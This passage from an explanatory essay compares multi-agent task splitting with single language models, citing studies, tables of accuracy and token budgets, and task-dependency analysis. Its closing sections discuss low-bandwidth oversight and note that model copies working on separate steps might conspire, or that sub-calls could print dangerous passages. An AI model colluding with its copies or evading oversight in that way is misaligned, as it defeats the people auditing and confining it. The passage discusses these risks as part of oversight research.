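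Meyerson and colleagues also had agents work out how to split multiplication problems. One agent split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine their answers, other agents voted on such proposals, and the process repeated for up to five levels. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This goes further than the puzzle, but textbooks already explain how to split up a multiplication problem. The researchers say it remains open whether there are important problems that nobody can split, or whose splits would take too much computation to find.

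### Comparisons on an equal budget

A split system often does better simply because it writes more. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving each system the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required several linked facts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. In the main split version, the model itself planned how to divide the question into steps, separate calls worked on the steps in turn and passed messages forward, and a last call combined the results.

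The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. In the debate version, two copies of the model answered the whole question and criticised each other.

| Thinking tokens | Unsplit | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

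A hundred tokens are too few for either kind of system to reason usefully, so the first row means little. With larger budgets the unsplit model was ahead on average, although debate nearly matched it. Debate had the advantage that both debaters saw the whole question, so it hardly counts as splitting the question. The token limits are also upper bounds, and the unsplit model usually wrote much less than its limit and still did as well or better.

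Tran and Kiela used 1,175 questions to compare an unsplit model with a system that split the work into steps, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The unsplit model was the only one right on 124 questions, and the split system was the only one right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the split system's work but not in its final answer. More often, the system's calls explored widely and lost sight of the question's conditions. The same breadth explains why only the split system was right on the 72, where the unsplit model had considered too few possibilities.

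They also give a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let C be everything an unsplit model can see, M the messages that other calls write after reading it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages cannot reveal more about the answer than the material they came from, so a perfect reasoner does at least as well with the whole. Real models reason imperfectly, though, and may use a short message better than a long text. The argument also concerns a reader who has only the messages. An agent with pointers can go back and ask about the original, so the inequality doesn't show that a tree of such agents must do worse.

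Tran and Kiela corrupted the material to see when real models would benefit from splitting the work into steps. The unsplit model was still ahead when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but working in steps was clearly better at 70 percent. When they added irrelevant sentences on the same subject, the unsplit model stayed ahead.

Results vary more on tasks that involve acting on a computer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with the same tools and computing budget for each. A group under a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis. But every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning in a game where each move limits the next. Groups without a coordinator also let far more of their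 members' errors through to the result.

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time. This threshold may not apply to other kinds of task. *PACE* (2026) points out that in Tran and Kiela's experiment, models working alone matched or beat debate at every level of accuracy, provided they had at least 500 tokens. The 45 percent figure also comes from a statistical model that explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing.

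Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They tested three existing methods of dividing work and their own, SAIGE, with at most four agents and no further delegation. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a complete code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
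| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

On the research reports, SAIGE gained about three points, but its agents wrote 25 million tokens, compared with 9 million for the single agent. On everyday tasks, it gained twelve points and its agents wrote only a third more. Its designers ran the comparison, so independent tests might be less favourable. They also found that adding agents or delegating more deeply did not reliably help, the opposite of GPT-5's result on pairs of list entries.

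### Where the pieces depend on one another

Yuan and colleagues explain their results with a diagram of a finished task, in which a line joins each step to any later step that depends on it. They call a line a bridge if removing it would split the diagram into two unconnected parts. A different agent can work on each side of a bridge, and only one result has to pass between them. In a report on three countries, for example, the research on each country may be almost independent until someone writes the comparison. In a long command-line session, however, a step may depend on many earlier ones, and no single message can replace them.

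The other experiments mostly fit this pattern.

| Effect of splitting | Task | What a piece needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Classifying entries in a long list | Nothing until the count |
| Helps | Towers of Hanoi with a known method | The last move and the current position |
| Usually helps | Research reports and everyday tasks | A few separate results |
| Makes little difference | Finding one phrase in a long text | Nothing, and unsplit models already succeed |
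| Usually hurts slightly | Questions that require several linked facts | Earlier answers and the exact conditions of the question |
| Hurts | Planning in a game | The consequences of all earlier moves |
| Hurts, unless someone supplies the split | Mathematics with linked subproblems | Results that the right division would identify |

The Tower of Hanoi shows that a long chain of dependent steps is not a problem in itself, because the position of the disks contains everything that matters about the earlier moves. A mathematician halfway through a proof has more to keep track of, including the reason for trying this approach and perhaps what went wrong with another, and there is no standard notation for recording all of that.

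Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish three ways a system can fall short of the best possible score. The split may discard something the task needs, the last call may combine the pieces badly, and the calls that read the pieces may make mistakes. The fraction of the best score that the system achieves is the product of the fractions kept at each of these steps. If the split keeps 90 percent, the combination 80 percent and the calls 95 percent (invented figures), the system achieves 68 percent of the best score. Better models can reduce the last two losses, but later calls can't recover information the split discarded.

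Their example of a good split involves finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one half of the list is 3, 8 and 20, and the other is 5, 9 and 14. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its half, the results are 8 and 9, and the right answer, 5, is lost. A planner that recognizes this problem has each call return its two smallest numbers, and the results, 3, 8, 5 and 9, are enough to find the answer. A call that sees only its own half cannot discover that the original instruction was wrong.

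Splitting has one clear advantage to set against these losses, since models make more mistakes as a text gets longer. Xu and colleagues found that weaker models reading a long text in pieces could beat GPT-4o reading it whole. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of the trade-off, in which splitting wins on long enough tasks if the total accuracy lost through long reading is greater than the accuracy lost in a handoff between agents, and never wins if it is smaller. The paper argues that researchers who disagreed about splitting had assumed different rates of decline with length.

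Much of the benefit in these experiments comes from current models using long texts less well than short ones, a weakness developers are working to remove. If they succeed, a rival who shows models the whole text will gain the most, which could make meta-execution less competitive. The case for small pieces will then rest on checking errors and on safety.

### How much each call reads

Most of these systems split work to make long texts manageable, and their pieces are far larger than those a low-bandwidth overseer would see. The estimates below again assume about one bit of information per character of English.

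| Setting | What one call may read | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplit GPT-5 | 272,000 tokens | 1.1 million bits |
| Sub-call in a recursive language model | 500,000 characters | 500,000 bits |
| A question of thirty words | The whole question | 180 bits |
| One move in the Towers of Hanoi | The position and the previous move | 33 bits |
| Low-bandwidth overseer | One of 10⁸ permitted inputs | 27 bits |

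A sub-call can read nearly half as much as the unsplit model, and about 18,000 times as much as Christiano would trust. The instructions to the main model encourage it to put many documents into one sub-call. The main model sees less of the text at a time, but it keeps a growing record of what it has looked at, and nothing prevents it from printing a dangerous passage. Zhang and colleagues say that safeguards for such systems need much more study.

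Only the Hanoi puzzle comes near the limit, and with 20 disks it exceeds it a hundredfold. Twenty disks can stand on three pegs in 3²⁰ legal ways, and almost every position could follow from three different moves, so a call has about 10¹⁰ possible inputs. With 15 disks there would be about 43 million, which fits. The designers could also keep 20 disks and use pointers to hide most of the position. To choose a move, a call needs only the top disk on each peg and whether the smallest disk has just moved, which leaves fewer than 20,000 possible inputs.

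Meyerson and colleagues expect such small steps to improve safety. They argue that a model that sees and can affect little of the world should be easier to confine and audit, and that copies working on separate steps should be less able to conspire. They did not test this. Christiano limited the overseer for similar reasons, though he worried more about harmful inputs.

Language models also make it more practical to build the table that could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. The Hanoi run used over three million calls, and recording a model's reply to each of 10⁸ inputs would take about thirty times as many. A program could check every reply for the Hanoi puzzle. For inputs like "When did #1 happen?", someone would still have to decide which replies were helpful, and whether a system built from them could find its own way to divide a problem.
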